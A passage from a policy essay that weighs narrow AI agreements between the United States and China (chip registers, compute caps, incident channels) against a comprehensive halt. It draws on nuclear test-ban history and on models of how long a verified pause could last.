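Talk of a future cap might also encourage governments to stockpile chips first. Barnett raises this possibility, and the superpowers similarly hurried to carry out large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Registering chips before governments are close to agreeing on a cap would make such stockpiles easier to find.

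### Could AI wait thirty-three years?

A gap of 33 years, like the one between the two test-ban treaties, would be far too long for AI on any estimate in the table. Even in the 19 months between the weak landmine protocol and the full ban, efficiency would increase 38-fold if it grew tenfold each year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause between two rival countries could last. The leader and the follower both stop advancing, but each could restart in secret. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a secret restart would succeed. The other country would then have less time to respond and would need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the cost of the necessary monitoring would exceed what one of the countries gains from the pause.

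In Gan's example, the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries would not agree at all. Joint progress on safety research, which both sides could verify, extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5.

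These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes several of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, because growing computing power drives the result.

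Gan also finds that a pause is harder to maintain between equals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for a narrow cap that lets the follower improve its algorithms and close the gap, because by the time governments were ready for a wider agreement, they might need better monitoring than at the start.

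Delay may also make a wider agreement impossible. The nuclear powers could stop testing in 1996 much as they could have in 1963, though their warheads were more advanced by then. AI developers who trained a dangerous model, however, could not easily prove that they had deleted it. Barnett notes that the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, small enough to copy easily, and that training produces many copies. If a dangerous model could do AI research on its own, a ban aimed at human researchers would have much less effect.

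Nobody knows when that would happen, or whether it would be as dangerous as Barnett fears. Barnett recommends acting early because governments may recognise the last good opportunity only after it has passed.

### The case for starting small

Some supporters of narrow steps disagree about almost everything beyond them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who backs the incident channel, wants to reduce misunderstandings while the United States keeps competing. War on the Rocks argues for confidence-building measures on similar grounds, since neither power wants a war started by a software error. Daley thinks advance warning of large training runs would be worth having even if it limited nothing. Barnett wants many of the same instruments so that governments can stop AI development later.

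The best argument for a partial agreement is that no government is offering a comprehensive one. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Shenzhen summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Rejecting a partial agreement would then only prolong the harm it could reduce, just as rejecting the test ban in 1963 would have prolonged fallout.

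The reply is that reducing the immediate harm is not enough if the longer-term danger grows quickly. More warning of a dangerous model would help little if neither side were able or willing to stop. A narrow agreement might also create its own defenders, as Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs did. To win over AI companies or the armed forces, an American president might promise that a cap would never apply to research on efficiency or to military systems. Such a promise would protect activities that a wider agreement would have to limit.

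The objection that a narrow agreement can hinder a broader one applies more strongly to a compute cap than to a register or an incident channel. A cap creates groups that benefit from the activities it exempts, and it may lead voters to believe that governments have dealt with the problem. Both effects are weaker with a register, which also makes later limits easier to check.

### The case for a halt

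MIRI makes the most detailed case for a comprehensive halt. The first article of its proposed agreement would forbid members to develop superintelligence, in wording modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). This would make the wider goal binding from the start, whereas the 1963 treaty put its wider goal in the preamble.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping, and cite surveys in which many experts put the risk at least that high. A partial limit might fail because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It therefore proposes a cap below the level of today's best models and restrictions on research.

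Partial membership would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but others did not, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The test ban could work despite French and Chinese explosions because they added limited fallout, but one country outside an AI agreement could build the system the members were trying to prevent.

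Critics can accept much of this and still doubt that a halt is the right demand. If the risk is far below 10 per cent, a halt might not be worth the lost medical and economic benefits. Restrictions on general AI research might also slow safety work, some of which requires studying advanced models. A comprehensive agreement would also need the most intrusive inspections, and the American president rejects much milder international rules.

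Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would instead agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI reach the level of top human experts, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. More capable models might help with safety research in the meantime. But Barnett's reasoning suggests that by 2035 monitors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is much harder than controlling training alone.

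The two camps are closer on first steps than these disagreements suggest, because MIRI also proposes to build its agreement in stages. Both could support a chip register next year. They would disagree about whether governments should also commit to a halt when they create the register, and about how long the register could remain the only binding step.

### Rules that keep up with the technology

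An adjustable cap would address some of the loosening. MIRI's draft treaty would let a technical body change the thresholds without legislatures having to ratify each change. The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits in much the same way. But in an agreement between the United States and China, either could block a change, as with amendments to the 1963 treaty.

One answer is to make tightening the default. The cap would fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to hold it steady, so neither could block the tightening alone. A government that disliked the schedule could still leave, so this would help only if both valued the agreement enough to stay.

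The schedule would also depend on an uncertain estimate of the yearly gain. If negotiators assumed a tenfold gain and the true figure was 3.5, the cap after two years would be about eight times stricter than they intended. If the true figure was 20, it would be four times looser. A joint panel could correct the rate by testing new methods on a standard task, though companies would have reasons to hide their best methods.

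Lowering the cap works only for a while. If it fell tenfold each year, a cap of 10^24 would reach 10^22 in two years. MIRI chose 10^22 as its reporting level partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and it acknowledges that smaller runs are harder to notice. Once the cap reached that level, governments would have to restrict research, monitor ordinary computing or find another way to identify dangerous models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. A first filter suits a testing rule better than a ban, because examiners can assess a model's capabilities once it exists, but a ban is meant to prevent dangerous models from existing.

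Reviews need to be much more frequent than the ozone treaty's, which are four years apart. Over four years, a tenfold annual gain would multiply the value of each FLOP by 10,000, and even the lowest estimate in the table would multiply it by 25. With reviews every six months, a tenfold annual gain would raise it about threefold between meetings.

A review date is safer than an expiry date like SALT I's, because an agreement can expire with nothing to replace it, as New START did. AI negotiators could make the monitoring permanent and require a new decision only on the level of the cap. They could also set a date to begin talks on a wider agreement, and there should be a penalty for missing it. The 1963 promise to seek a comprehensive test ban had little force until 1995, when other countries could withhold their support for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of an AI agreement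 that refused to negotiate might, for example, lose access to shared computing facilities.

Joint research on verification should begin before the governments agree on a cap. Daley proposes that officials, companies, chip makers and independent scientists test what each method can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it exposes. He wants short cycles that participants can revise, because the Group of Scientific Experts took two decades. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a panel trusted by both sides would review sensitive results and publish how uncertain those results are. Each country could begin with its own exercises, so the work need not wait for a treaty.

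Gan's model gives some idea of how much the research might help. Halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the pause in the example, about twice as much as verified progress on safety does. Barnett urges governments to fund the research or require chip makers to do it, and to make sure the devices can withstand attacks by states, which current prototypes cannot be relied on to do.

Research can also become an excuse for delay. The 1960 plan addressed this with a temporary halt to small underground tests during the research. An AI agreement could likewise cap the largest training runs at their current size for a year while experts tested the monitoring. Governments would have to accept imperfect checks during that year, as Eisenhower was willing to do, but they would have a reason to finish the research on time.
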